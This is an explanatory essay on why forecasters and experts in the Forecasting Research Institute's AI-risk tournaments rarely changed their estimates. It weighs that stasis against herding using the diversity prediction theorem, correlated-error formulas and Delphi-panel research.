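# When AI-risk forecasters debate and do not change their minds: failure, or safeguard against herding?

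## What happened when AI-risk experts and forecasters tried to persuade each other?

In 2022 and 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to forecast better, ran two projects in which people who disagreed about the danger from artificial intelligence (AI) tried to change each other's minds. Some were specialists in AI or other threats to humanity, and most of the rest were generalists with unusually good forecasting records. They read, wrote and argued for weeks or months, and the first project offered money for persuading others, but their views hardly changed. In the first project, the specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 about eight times higher than the generalists did. In the second, which had recruited people for their opposed views, one group's final estimate of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe was more than 150 times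 the other's.

FRI found that people's forecasts changed little or not at all after they exchanged views. This seems odd at first. If two careful people have studied the same question and one says 3% while the other says a third of 1%, each has some reason to wonder what the other has noticed, and one would expect at least one of them to shift after they have explained themselves.

A probability forecast states how likely the forecaster thinks an event is, from 0% to 100%. A single forecast is hard to judge, since an event with a 20% chance still happens one time in five, but a large set of forecasts is easier to judge. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions, most of them geopolitical,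 such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. IARPA graded them with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities a person gave and what happened, so lower is better. Someone who gave a 70% chance to an event that then occurred would score 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, while someone who gave it 20% would score 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28.

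The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, and FRI's term "superforecaster" comes from it. FRI's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* defines superforecasters as seasoned forecasters with a record of accuracy on shorter-run questions in that project's tournaments. The IARPA questions looked between a month and a year ahead, and the organisers chose them so that a reasonable answer would fall between 10% and 90%. Extinction by 2100 lies outside both limits. Brier scoring would not help much with it either. If humanity survives the century, a forecast of 3% will score 0.0018 and a forecast of 0.38% will score 0.00003, and both would look like good forecasts.

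A panel is a group of people who answer the same forecasting question, and an aggregate is a single forecast computed from their answers. FRI mostly reports the median, which is the middle answer when the forecasts are ranked. The choice of aggregate matters when a few people give answers far above the rest. The superforecasters' median for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, but one of them had answered 21.9% at the first stage, according to a comment by one of FRI's researchers on that summary. In a group of about 90, that answer alone adds roughly a quarter of a percentage point to the mean, over two thousand times the median. The median does not depend on how far out the extreme answers lie. It can therefore stay the same while people on either side of it change their minds, so an unchanged median is weaker evidence than it seems that people kept their views.

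### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The first project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), ran from June through October 2022 and had 169 participants. Most of the experts worked on the relevant threats in academic departments, research laboratories or think tanks, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which relies on the tournament for its estimates of biological risk.

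Published accounts disagree about how many superforecasters and experts took part. The summary from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while others give 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The dropout figures show that the second count is right. Of the 111 people who finished all four stages, 72 were superforecasters and 39 were experts. A reader's comment under FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* puts the dropout rates at 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts, which matches the second count. The first would give 10% and 56%.

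About 42% of the experts in the XPT had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement regard AI as one of the gravest threats to humanity. The experts were not a random sample, so their views may not represent their fields as a whole.

The tournament had four stages and 59 questions, on topics including nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and AI. Participants first forecast alone, so FRI had a forecast from each of them that the others had not influenced. FRI then put superforecasters and experts into separate online groups. In the third stage, it merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated the questions again and submitted new individual forecasts. A fourth stage followed, and forecasting closed on 31 October 2022. Collecting forecasts in rounds is an old idea, best known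 from the Delphi method, in which anonymous panellists see the group's answers between rounds.

Paying people for accurate forecasts about 2100 is awkward because the money would arrive too late. FRI instead offered bonuses for writing rationales that persuaded others and for predicting what other participants would forecast, which it calls "intersubjective" prediction. FRI was testing the idea that skill at predicting other people's forecasts may be an early sign of skill at predicting distant events. The second bonus may help explain why nobody moved, because it rewarded participants for knowing what others believed, whether or not they agreed. A worried expert who privately held to 5% could earn it by correctly predicting that the superforecasters would say something under 1%. The payments therefore gave people a reason to argue well and listen closely, but little reason to change their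 minds.

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, summarised the hope behind the design: with the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill in the same room, the two groups ought to converge on good predictions. They did not. By FRI's summary, the median superforecaster gave AI-caused human extinction by 2100 a probability of 0.38%, and the median domain expert gave it 3%. For extinction from any cause the figures were 1% and 6%, and for a catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, they were 9% and 20%. The groups stood furthest apart on AI and closest together on nuclear war. (The 1% and 6% sometimes turn up as the AI figures. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, quoted them that way from memory in an interview.)

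The decimal places in these numbers deserve little trust. In that interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger says that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the figures could be too high or too low. FRI also surveyed the general public, whose estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when it asked for odds ("one in so many") instead of percentages. An FRI employee, replying to a reader in a personal capacity, thought the tournament's participants were less prone to this effect because the experts had mostly formed views beforehand and the superforecasters were fluent in probabilities. That seems plausible, but FRI had not tested it on the participants, and the gap at issue here is only a factor of eight.

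Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that over four months of discussion "neither side materially moved the other's views", and they suspect that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought. More than half of the experts had left by the end, so a change in the expert median between the first and last stages might only reflect who dropped out. This worry is smallest for the most active participants, and according to FRI's announcement, few of them changed their minds either.

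It is less clear whether the XPT gave persuasion a fair chance. In the comments under the announcement, one participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten the question, and that their team was a dozen or so mostly anonymous usernames. Another doubted that comment threads were adequate and had wanted to set up calls. Alexander raised a related objection, which FRI later took up, that many participants may never have met the arguments about AI extinction before. Even a clever person, he argued, may not be able to absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions.

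### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

FRI followed up the tournament with a second project, limited to AI, to understand why people disagreed so much about its risk. The project was an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which people who disagree try to find out what would settle or at least explain their disagreement. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe recruiting 22 people in April and May 2023, 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned", because the two groups disagreed strongly about AI. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. All of the concerned were domain experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy (the grant-maker that funded the project) and members of the effective altruism community.

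Over eight weeks the participants read background material, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the participants' main task was to find cruxes, nearer-term questions whose answers would change someone's forecast on it. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which world GDP stays under $1 trillion (in 2022 dollars) or the population stays under one million, continuously, for at least a million years, starting before 2100. A disaster that killed half of humanity would not count if the survivors rebuilt.

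The median skeptic's estimate of this risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12% by the end, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%.

The gap between the two groups' forecasts shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, and nearly all of the change came from the concerned group. Their estimate fell from 250 times the skeptic estimate to about 167 times. The forecasts therefore converged somewhat, but there was much less persuasion. Many participants did not credit their updates to arguments they had heard during the project. Six of the concerned lowered their forecasts, and three of the six attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, which they would have read about anyway. And since the organisers had chosen people for holding strong views, one might expect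 a little drift back toward the middle even without any debate.

Because FRI chose the two groups because they disagreed, the 250-fold gap between them doesn't show how far apart AI researchers and forecasters are in general. The XPT is a better guide to that, since it recruited more broadly, and its gap was far smaller. The 2023 project could test whether people with firm, opposing opinions would change their minds when they had time to discuss a single subject together.

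Rosenberg and colleagues found "moderate evidence against" the idea that people had simply not engaged. They point to the hours participants spent, the care taken in choosing them, and each group's ability to summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and in surveys afterwards. In the interview, Karger was blunter. He thought the idea could be rejected, and he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement where 50 to 100 had not. This is a fair challenge, but it comes from the people who ran the project, and no one has yet tried 1,000 hours. The concerned group's median was also only 31 hours, well short of the range he gave.

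The two sides seem to have stayed apart because they started from different assumptions. The skeptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the rapid extinction of a species as widespread as ours unlikely. The concerned reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did to the large mammals of most continents. The concerned were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics doubted that such arguments help much in forecasting and wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated. Two people with these differences could understand each other completely and still not change their minds.

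The skeptics and the concerned participants were close on some questions from the start. Both groups thought AI would very likely exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 (the median skeptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%). Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, a halving of the population, and a collapse in human well-being. The median estimate was 30% among skeptics and 40% among concerned participants. Much of the disagreement was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force deciding the future in 2045, and the median skeptic in 2450. Several skeptics were uneasy at being called unconcerned, and one said they considered a 1% risk high.

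This lack of change may be less unusual than it sounds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects. About 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said that it was complicated. The first figure is probably too high, because the scholars were describing their own open-mindedness after the fact.

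Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at FRI later reported two studies in which neither group changed its long-term estimates (*Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, *Risk Analysis*, 2025). The result has therefore held in both a large tournament on many threats and small groups focused on one, but FRI designed all of this work, and nobody outside it has yet run a comparable test.

There are two ways to interpret the fact that participants mostly didn't change their minds. The first is that it was a failure, because bias, loyalty to their own side or attachment to a worldview kept them from giving enough weight to serious arguments from capable people. If so, at least one group ended months of debate about as wrong as it began.

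On the other view, the lack of movement was a safeguard. Combining forecasts improves accuracy to the extent that the forecasters' errors are uncorrelated, because uncorrelated errors tend to cancel. Panellists who give way out of deference end up copying one another (herding), and the panel then holds less information than its size suggests. Two groups that keep to their own judgments also keep their errors separate, so those errors can still cancel.

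## Why can a panel gain from errors that stay different?

When several people estimate the same number, their separate errors can cancel in the average. The squared error of their mean equals the average of their individual squared errors minus the variance of their estimates. The variance is the average squared distance between each estimate and the group's mean, so it measures how much the group disagrees. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived this identity for groups of neural networks that pool their outputs. The social scientist Scott Page calls it the diversity prediction theorem in *Leveraging Diversity*, where "diversity" means the variance.

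The proof is short. Call the group's mean c, the true value θ and one person's estimate s. That person's error, s − θ, is the sum of two gaps: s − c, their distance from the group, and c − θ, the group's distance from the truth. Squaring the sum gives

(s − θ)² = (s − c)² + (c − θ)² + 2(s − c)(c − θ).

Now average this over everyone in the group. The last term disappears, because distances above a mean always balance distances below it. Rearranging the rest gives

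(c − θ)² = average of (s − θ)² − average of (s − c)².

The algebra is the same when some members count for more than others, as long as the weights add up to one. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives a line-by-line proof.

Suppose four people estimate 4, 8, 12 and 20, and the true value is 9. Their squared errors are 25, 1, 9 and 121, which average 39. The mean estimate is 11, and the estimates' squared distances from it are 49, 9, 1 and 81, which average 35. The mean misses the true value by 2, so the crowd's squared error is 4, which equals 39 − 35.

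Page uses the statistician Francis Galton's 1907 analysis of a contest to guess the weight of an ox at an exhibition in Plymouth. The average individual squared error was 2,956.0 and the diversity of the guesses was 2,955.4, so the crowd's squared error was 0.6. The mean guess missed by less than one pound, while a typical visitor missed by about 54.

The identity holds for any set of numbers, but it guarantees only that the mean does at least as well as the average member, not that it beats most members. The person who said 8, for instance, did better than the crowd. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, examined almost 10,000 sets of economic forecasts from a long-running survey of professional forecasters. The crowd beat all of its members in less than 2% of the sets and most of its members in less than 70%. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, a LessWrong post, objects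 to treating the identity as an argument for deferring to the majority. The objection seems right, at least for someone with good reason to think they are better than the average member.

Greater diversity doesn't guarantee greater accuracy either. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains that the more diverse of two groups has the more accurate mean if their average individual errors are equal, but that adding diversity often raises the average individual error. Suppose a fifth person joins the four above and says 40. Diversity rises from 35 to about 163, but the average individual error rises to about 223, and the crowd's squared error rises from 4 to about 61. If the newcomer says 1 instead, the mean becomes 9 and the crowd's error is zero, although the newcomer's own guess is worse than all but one of the others. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu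 and colleagues, 2014) gives a general method for determining when a panel should prefer a less skilled judge who errs differently to a more skilled one who errs like everybody else.

In professional forecasts of US nominal GDP, Reia and Fontanari found that the crowd's error tended to be larger when the forecasters disagreed more. This is probably because hard questions lead to both more disagreement and larger errors. A wide spread in AI-risk forecasts may partly be a sign that the question is hard.

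*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the identity also covers yes-or-no questions, where the true value is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Take one forecaster at 0.12% and another at 20%, the final medians of the two camps in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project. Their mean is 10.06%, and their diversity is 0.0099 whatever happens. If no catastrophe comes, the average individual squared error will be 0.0200 and the squared error of the mean will be 0.0101, although the skeptic alone would do better still. If a catastrophe does come, the average individual squared error will be 0.819 and the squared error of the mean will be 0.809. Averaging reduces the error by the same amount in both cases, but that is about half of the error in the first case and only about 1% in the second.

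Disagreement sets a minimum on forecasters' average error, even before the answer is known. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that the average individual squared error can never be smaller than the diversity, since otherwise the crowd's squared error would be negative. Whatever the right probability of catastrophe was in 2023, at least one of the two medians was more than 9.9 percentage points from it. Close agreement doesn't show that a panel is accurate, since its members could all be badly wrong.

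### What happens when the panel converges

Panellists do not always harm the crowd by moving closer together. The move reduces diversity, which the identity subtracts, but it also changes their individual errors. Here are the same four people, with a true value of 9, after they move halfway toward different targets.

| Movement | Estimates | Mean | Median | Average individual squared error | Diversity | Crowd's squared error |
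|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 8, 12, 20 | 11 | 10 | 39 | 35 | 4 |
| Halfway to the mean (11) | 7.5, 9.5, 11.5, 15.5 | 11 | 10.5 | 12.75 | 8.75 | 4 |
| Halfway to the loudest member (20) | 12, 14, 16, 20 | 15.5 | 15 | 51 | 8.75 | 42.25 |
| Halfway to the most accurate member (8) | 6, 8, 10, 14 | 9.5 | 9 | 9 | 8.75 | 0.25 |

Diversity falls to 8.75 whichever way they move, because halving the distances between forecasts divides their variance by four. The crowd's error stays at 4 if they move toward the mean, rises more than tenfold if they move toward 20, and falls almost to zero if they move toward 8. Convergence makes the mean less accurate only when it moves the mean away from the truth, so an observer who knew only that the panel had converged could not tell whether its mean had become better or worse.

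Moving toward the mean cuts the individuals' average squared error by two thirds and does not make the crowd less accurate. So the safeguard argument is wrong if it means that any movement weakens a panel. It is persuasive when a few people who are not especially accurate pull the rest toward them.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, describe this pull with one number, ω, between 0 and 1. The crowd's final estimate is ω times the influential member's first estimate plus (1 − ω) times the mean of everyone's first estimates. If ω is one half and the influential member's first estimate is 20, the final estimate is 10 + 5.5 = 15.5, as in the table. They conclude that concentrated influence can help or hurt, depending on how the first estimates are distributed, and experiments on social influence support this.

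Differences in accuracy matter too. Tian, Wang and Bullo (2022), in *How Social Influence Affects the Wisdom of Crowds in Influence Networks*, assume that first estimates are independent and right on average, but that some are noisier than others. They prove that influence improves the crowd's estimate if it gives the more accurate members more weight, though not too much more, and worsens it if it gives them less. Suppose two panellists have error variances of 1 and 2. The plain mean of their estimates has a variance of 0.75. Giving the more accurate panellist two thirds of the weight lowers this to 0.67, the minimum for any weighting. Giving that panellist all the weight raises it to 1, because the panel then ignores the other's estimate.

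When forecasters all move halfway to their mean, the mean stays the same but the median can change. If the four people in the table do this, their median rises from 10 to 10.5, which in this case is further from the truth. The change can be far larger with forecasts of rare events. In the XPT, a single high answer made the superforecasters' mean for AI-caused extinction by 2030 more than two thousand times their median. If they had all moved halfway to that mean, the median would have risen more than a thousandfold.

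The same thing happens to the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the estimates and suits quantities that range over several orders of magnitude. *The ambiguous role of social influence on the wisdom of crowds* (Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, 2020) models people who are pulled both toward the group's mean and back toward their own first opinion. When the two pulls are equally strong, people settle halfway, as in the table. The ordinary mean stays the same, but the geometric mean shifts, in the table from about 9.4 to about 10.6. Mavrodiev and Schweitzer find that this kind of influence improves the geometric mean only if it started far from the truth. Whether a panel's forecast moved can therefore depend on which aggregate the organisers report.

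### How many opinions does a panel hold?

The identity describes estimates people have already made. To work out how much a panel is likely to gain from its size, we have to treat the errors as random and ask how strongly they are correlated.

Suppose that each of n panellists makes an error that is zero on average and has variance σ², and that the errors of any two panellists have correlation ρ. A correlation of 0 means that one person's error gives no hint of another's, and a correlation of 1 means that the errors are identical. If we add up all n errors, the variance of the total contains n terms of σ², one for each person, and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

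σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

The formula assumes that all members are equally accurate, every pair's errors are equally correlated, the panel takes a plain mean, and the members share no common bias. A real panel will violate all of these assumptions to some degree, but the formula is still a useful guide to the size of the gain.

As n grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks toward zero and the first does not change. We can express the loss as an effective panel size, n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ], which is the number of independent forecasters whose mean would be equally accurate. For the 2023 project's 22 people, the effective size is 22 if ρ is 0, about 7 if ρ is 0.1 and about 1.9 if ρ is 0.5. Recruiting more people hardly helps, because the effective size can never exceed 1/ρ. The XPT's 169 participants would amount to about 9.5 independent forecasters if ρ were 0.1, and about 2 if it were 0.5.

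Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, made this point for expert advice in general and called the upper bounds on what dependent sources can provide "remarkably low". *Why Are Experts Correlated?* concludes that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile, but notes that agreement between experts varies a good deal between fields.

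Aitchison and colleagues, who work at a forecasting company, saw something similar when they combined forecasts from AI systems. They tested five language models on 113 yes-or-no questions and found that the best mixture of five forecasts per question drew on four of the models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were both accurate but gave very similar forecasts, so leaving out either one lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out Grok 4, which ranked only third on its own, lowered the score by about 1.7 points because its forecasts differed more from the rest. The test was small and they give no confidence intervals, so the ranking deserves more trust than the exact figures.

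People's errors are often correlated because they share information. *Combining Overlapping Information* analyses the case in which experts' opinions depend on one another for this reason. If each panellist's error has two independent parts, one from sources everybody read and one from their own reasoning, then ρ is the fraction of the error variance that comes from the common sources. If half of it does, ρ is 0.5, and 22 panellists are worth about two independent ones. This can happen without the panellists talking to each other or feeling any pressure to agree, if they all relied on, say, the same influential estimate of when human-level AI will arrive.

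Forecasters who keep their first-round forecasts preserve independence only if their first-round errors were independent, and there is reason to doubt that they were in the AI-risk panels. The concerned participants of 2023 came through a narrow set of contacts, and most of the skeptics were superforecasters, whose shared training and habits of reasoning could also produce shared mistakes. Nobody can measure the correlation between errors directly, because that would take many resolved questions of the same kind, which forecasts of extinction by 2100 don't provide.

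Suppose, for illustration, that errors within each camp of 11 have a correlation of 0.5 and that errors in different camps are uncorrelated. Each camp is then worth about 1.8 independent forecasters, and the whole panel about 3.7. If debate made errors as correlated between camps as they are within them, the panel would be worth only about 1.9. Stasis would prevent this second loss, about half of the panel's remaining value, which is a real benefit. But the larger loss, from 22 to 3.7, would have happened before the debate began.

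The case for keeping the camps apart is strongest if their errors tend to have opposite signs. Davis-Stober and colleagues find that a crowd improves most on its individual members when their judgments are as negatively correlated as possible, rather than independent. If the correlation between members of opposite camps were −0.2 in the example above, the panel's effective size would rise from 3.7 to 5.8. A negative correlation would require the skeptics' forecasts to be too low, more often than not, when the concerned camp's forecasts were too high.

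But discussion can also make each person more accurate, lowering σ² while it raises ρ. Suppose that debate among 22 people raised the correlation from 0.1 to 0.5. The expression in brackets would rise from 0.14 to 0.52, so each person's error variance would have to fall by about 73% to leave the mean no worse. That would be a large improvement from a few weeks of discussion, though it is possible. If 22 people with independent errors all adopted their group's mean, their errors would become perfectly correlated and their effective number would fall to one. But each person's error variance would also fall to σ²/22, so the mean would be exactly as good as before. Losing independence does no harm when the new forecasts give each member's information its proper weight.

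### Errors that everyone shares

The formula above assumed that the panel's possible errors average out to zero. Page gives a fuller version, in which the crowd's expected squared error is B² + Var/n + [(n − 1)/n]Cov. Var is the members' average variance, Cov is the average covariance between pairs of them, and B is their average bias, meaning the amount by which they tend to be too high or too low. Only the middle term is sure to shrink as the panel grows. Suppose everyone tends to be 4 too high and their remaining errors are independent with a variance of 36. One person has an expected squared error of 16 + 36 = 52. For 22 people it is about 17.6, and for a million people it is still slightly over 16, because averaging cancels only errors that differ between members and everyone shares this bias.

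The panel that moved toward its loudest member gave estimates of 12, 14, 16 and 20, all above the true value of 9. Its members missed by 6.5 on average, and the mean of their estimates also missed by 6.5, because there were no underestimates to offset the overestimates. The mean's squared error was lower than the members' average squared error only because squaring penalises large misses more heavily.

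A crowd can therefore beat its typical member and still be inaccurate. Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalysed a study in which experimenters had given people information that made their sports predictions more biased. In every version of the experiment, the average of the predictions still did better than the individuals, but it was not particularly accurate.

On a single question, nobody can distinguish a shared bias from a correlated error, since a misleading source shifts all its readers' answers in either case. Over many questions, correlated errors are too high on some and too low on others, while a shared bias keeps shifting answers in the same direction. A long record would therefore separate the two, but AI-risk panels have no such record on the questions that matter most to them.

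A shared bias also may not show up as disagreement. The question format that changed the public's answers so much might have raised both tournament groups' forecasts together, and comparing the groups would not have exposed it. The same could be true of the questions on which the two sides agreed. In 2023 the two camps' medians were only two points apart on whether AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant domains by 2100. If both were wrong for the same reason, averaging them would barely reduce the error.

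## Does convergence in Delphi panels show better judgment or conformity?

The arithmetic of averaging doesn't show whether people who move toward a group's view are moving toward the truth. The longest record of how people respond to a group's view comes from the Delphi method, in which people forecast anonymously over several rounds. Researchers at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, began developing it in the early 1950s. Experimenters have often used it on questions whose answers they could look up, so they could check who changed their answers and whether the changes made them more accurate.

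In a classical Delphi panel, the first round has no set questions. Panellists write down which issues they think matter, and a facilitator turns their replies into a questionnaire. In the second round they answer it with numbers, such as the year by which they expect some technology to exist. The facilitator then sends everyone the median and the quartiles (the two values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers). In the third round panellists may revise their answers. Those who remain outside the quartiles may have to give reasons, which the facilitator passes on without names. The rounds continue until the answers settle, and the group's forecast is the mean or median of the final answers. Rowe and Wright, in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe this as the ideal, and add that laboratory studies usually skip the open first round and often don't ask for reasons.

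Delphi's designers wanted to avoid the problems of meetings. Norman Dalkey, who introduced the repeated rounds with Olaf Helmer, listed three in *The Delphi Method* (1969). Groups follow whoever talks most, though there is "very little correlation between pressure of speech and knowledge". Much of the talk serves the speakers' interests and has little to do with the problem. And people give way to a majority. Anonymity was meant to weaken dominant individuals, and the facilitator's summaries to cut out irrelevant talk. To reduce the pressure to conform, the designers made the group's answer a statistic, which the panel could produce without agreeing, so a wide spread of opinion at the end was a legitimate result.

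### What panellists did in the RAND experiments

In 1968 Dalkey and his colleagues paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to estimate almanac figures, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. The students would not know the answers but would know something relevant. There were 14 groups of 11 to 30 people. Between rounds they usually saw only the median and quartiles, and they could not look anything up.

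First-round answers to a single question often differed by a factor of ten thousand, but they moved closer together after feedback. Dalkey compared the group's median before and after feedback on 220 questions and found that it became more accurate on 89, became less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80, so 64% of the changes were improvements. A split that uneven would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, and none of the eleven groups he counted got worse on more questions than it improved on. But the gain in accuracy was small, much smaller than the fall in spread. Individuals gained more than their groups did, as the arithmetic of averaging predicts, mostly because people with extreme answers moved toward the median.

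The distance between a person's answer and the group's median best predicted whether they changed it. The chance of a change rose almost in a straight line with that distance, until the answer was about twice as far from the median as the nearer quartile was. The size of the change depended on both that distance and the answer's distance from the truth. Of two people equally far from the median, the one further from the true answer tended to move more. Dalkey compared this to two forces acting on each panellist, one toward the median and one toward the true answer, and judged the "pull of the median" to be much stronger.

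People can move toward a correct answer they did not know. Dalkey supposed that some relevant information stayed unused after the first round and that feedback brought it into use, though he could not explain how. One plausible explanation is that students who see that their answer is far from everyone else's reconsider their reasons for it, then keep the answer if the reasons are good and change it if they were guessing.

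Some of the improvement could have come from answering a second time. Dalkey tested this by asking one group to answer 20 questions again a day later without seeing statistics. Its median improved on nine questions and got worse on nine, while a comparison group that saw the statistics improved on eight and got worse on five. In another experiment, a group that answered again after half an hour without statistics improved on four and got worse on seven. The differences favour feedback, but 20 questions is a small test. When the group that had waited a day saw the statistics in a third round, it again improved on as many questions as it got worse on.

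Dalkey concluded that "too much convergence has occurred". In the first round, the average error of a group's median was roughly proportional to the spread of the group's answers, so close agreement was a fair sign of accuracy. In the second round, the error was larger for any given spread, because feedback had brought the panellists' answers closer together than their accuracy justified.

Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, tried to weaken the pull of the median by telling each panellist only where their answer ranked in the group. On 20 general-information questions, they found no improvement over showing the median and quartiles. When they added a relevant fact to the statistics, panellists changed more answers and accuracy improved by a statistically significant amount.

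### Evidence that panellists conform

In the RAND data, Dalkey found that far more panellists moved exactly to the nearest quartile than a general drift toward the median would explain. This is one sign of conformity, because moving to the nearest quartile is the smallest change that puts an answer in the middle half of the group. Panellists who had learned something about telephones in Africa would have no particular reason to stop there.

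Experimenters have also given panels false medians to see how far the number alone will move people, as M. Scheibe, M. Skutsch and J. Schofer did for their chapter in the collection edited by Linstone and Turoff (1975). In a study published in 1977, two groups of thirty US Air Force officers, all studying for a master's degree in business, responded to thirty factual statements. Each group saw falsified statistics on a different fifteen. The officers' answers moved toward the value the experimenter wanted, and extra rounds made the manipulation more effective. The manipulation also worked on a panel that dealt with questions of value. Officers who received false statistics generally became less confident, however competent they had thought themselves at the start.

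People who know little about a question have good reason to move toward a group's median, and the officers had no reason to think the one they were given was false, so they were not necessarily being weak. Rowe and Wright make this point about students estimating the diameter of Jupiter. Moving toward the average is arguably the right strategy for them, though it may not help much when the others are guessing too. False-feedback experiments therefore cannot separate deference to evidence from a wish to fit in, but they do show that a panel can converge on a made-up number.

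Delphi panels can converge through conformity alone, even if no one on them knows anything about the subject. In *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, Birko, Dove and Özdemir simulated three-round surveys in which, in the standard case, 20 "experts" began by giving 12 items random ratings from 1 to 10. In later rounds, each expert moved toward the average of the nearest cluster of opinion by a preset fraction, from 0 (no movement) to 1 (all the way to the average). Across that range, the share of pairs of experts who gave the same rating changed by as much as 0.48, and Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, changed by as much as 0.50. Five other measures changed by at least 0.20, and two hardly changed. Since the initial ratings were random, all of the extra agreement came from the conformity setting.

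A stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move. In the 1930s, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif found that when several people estimate this movement aloud, their estimates converge. Harold Sackman used this effect to illustrate what he called "specious consensus" in *Delphi Critique*, his hostile 1975 assessment of the Delphi method.

Users of Delphi still often treat a fall in spread as consensus. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a section of a forecasting textbook, says that satisfactory consensus means a satisfactory fall in the variability of responses. Dayé (2018), in *How to train your oracle*, a history of Delphi's early decades at RAND, concludes that users are not justified in reading convergence this way. Consensus implies a shared view, but a panellist may change an estimate without changing an opinion. *The Delphi technique as forecasting* (2014), a blog summary of the research,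 describes a study that measured agreement after the panel had finished. Agreement had increased little, and the panellists seemed to have adjusted their estimates to suit the group. This evidence is second-hand and deserves limited weight, but anyone could repeat the test by asking panellists privately, some weeks later, what they think.

Rowe, Wright and McColl's 2005 paper *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* lists three things in its subtitle that might determine which panellists change their judgments: majority influence, expertise and confidence. If expertise determines who changes, convergence is a good sign, because people who know less are giving way to those who know more. If the majority does, the panel drifts toward what most members already thought. Confidence would help only if confident people knew more, which Bolger and Wright doubt in *Improving the Delphi process*.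 Drawing on a review of social psychology, they argue that pressure toward consensus survives anonymity and that other panellists may read confidence as a sign of status, although it is a poor guide to expertise.

The best evidence on which kind of influence improves forecasts comes from an experiment by Rowe and Wright (1996). Some panellists forecast again without feedback, some saw the group's means and medians, and some saw other people's reasons without any averages. Accuracy rose in all three conditions, most of all among those who saw reasons. Those panellists were the least inclined to change their forecasts, but the changes they made tended to improve accuracy. People who saw only averages, or nothing, made larger changes that did not tend to be improvements. Psychologists distinguish normative influence, the wish to fit in with others, from informational influence, which is persuasion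 by evidence. On these results, normative influence changes forecasts more, but informational influence is more likely to improve them.

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's two AI-risk projects exchanged long written arguments, so they were closer to the panellists who saw reasons than to those who saw only averages. This experiment suggests that such participants would change their forecasts only slightly, so the lack of movement is less surprising than it would be in a panel that had seen only medians.

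### Evidence that Delphi improves accuracy

Most studies find that Delphi panels are more accurate after the rounds than before them, so the case against Delphi is incomplete. Rowe and Wright reviewed the studies in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999) and counted 12 in which Delphi groups beat statistical groups, 2 in which they lost and 2 ties. In a statistical group, people never interact and the researcher averages their estimates. Where a study had no separate statistical group, Rowe and Wright compared the panel's final answer with its own first-round average. They name the studies in a later chapter, and adding them up confirms the count.

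| What the study found | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Accuracy rose significantly over the rounds | 5 |
| Delphi did better more often than not, or by a margin short of statistical significance | 5 |
| Delphi did better under some conditions only | 2 |
| No substantial difference | 2 |
| Delphi did worse | 2 |

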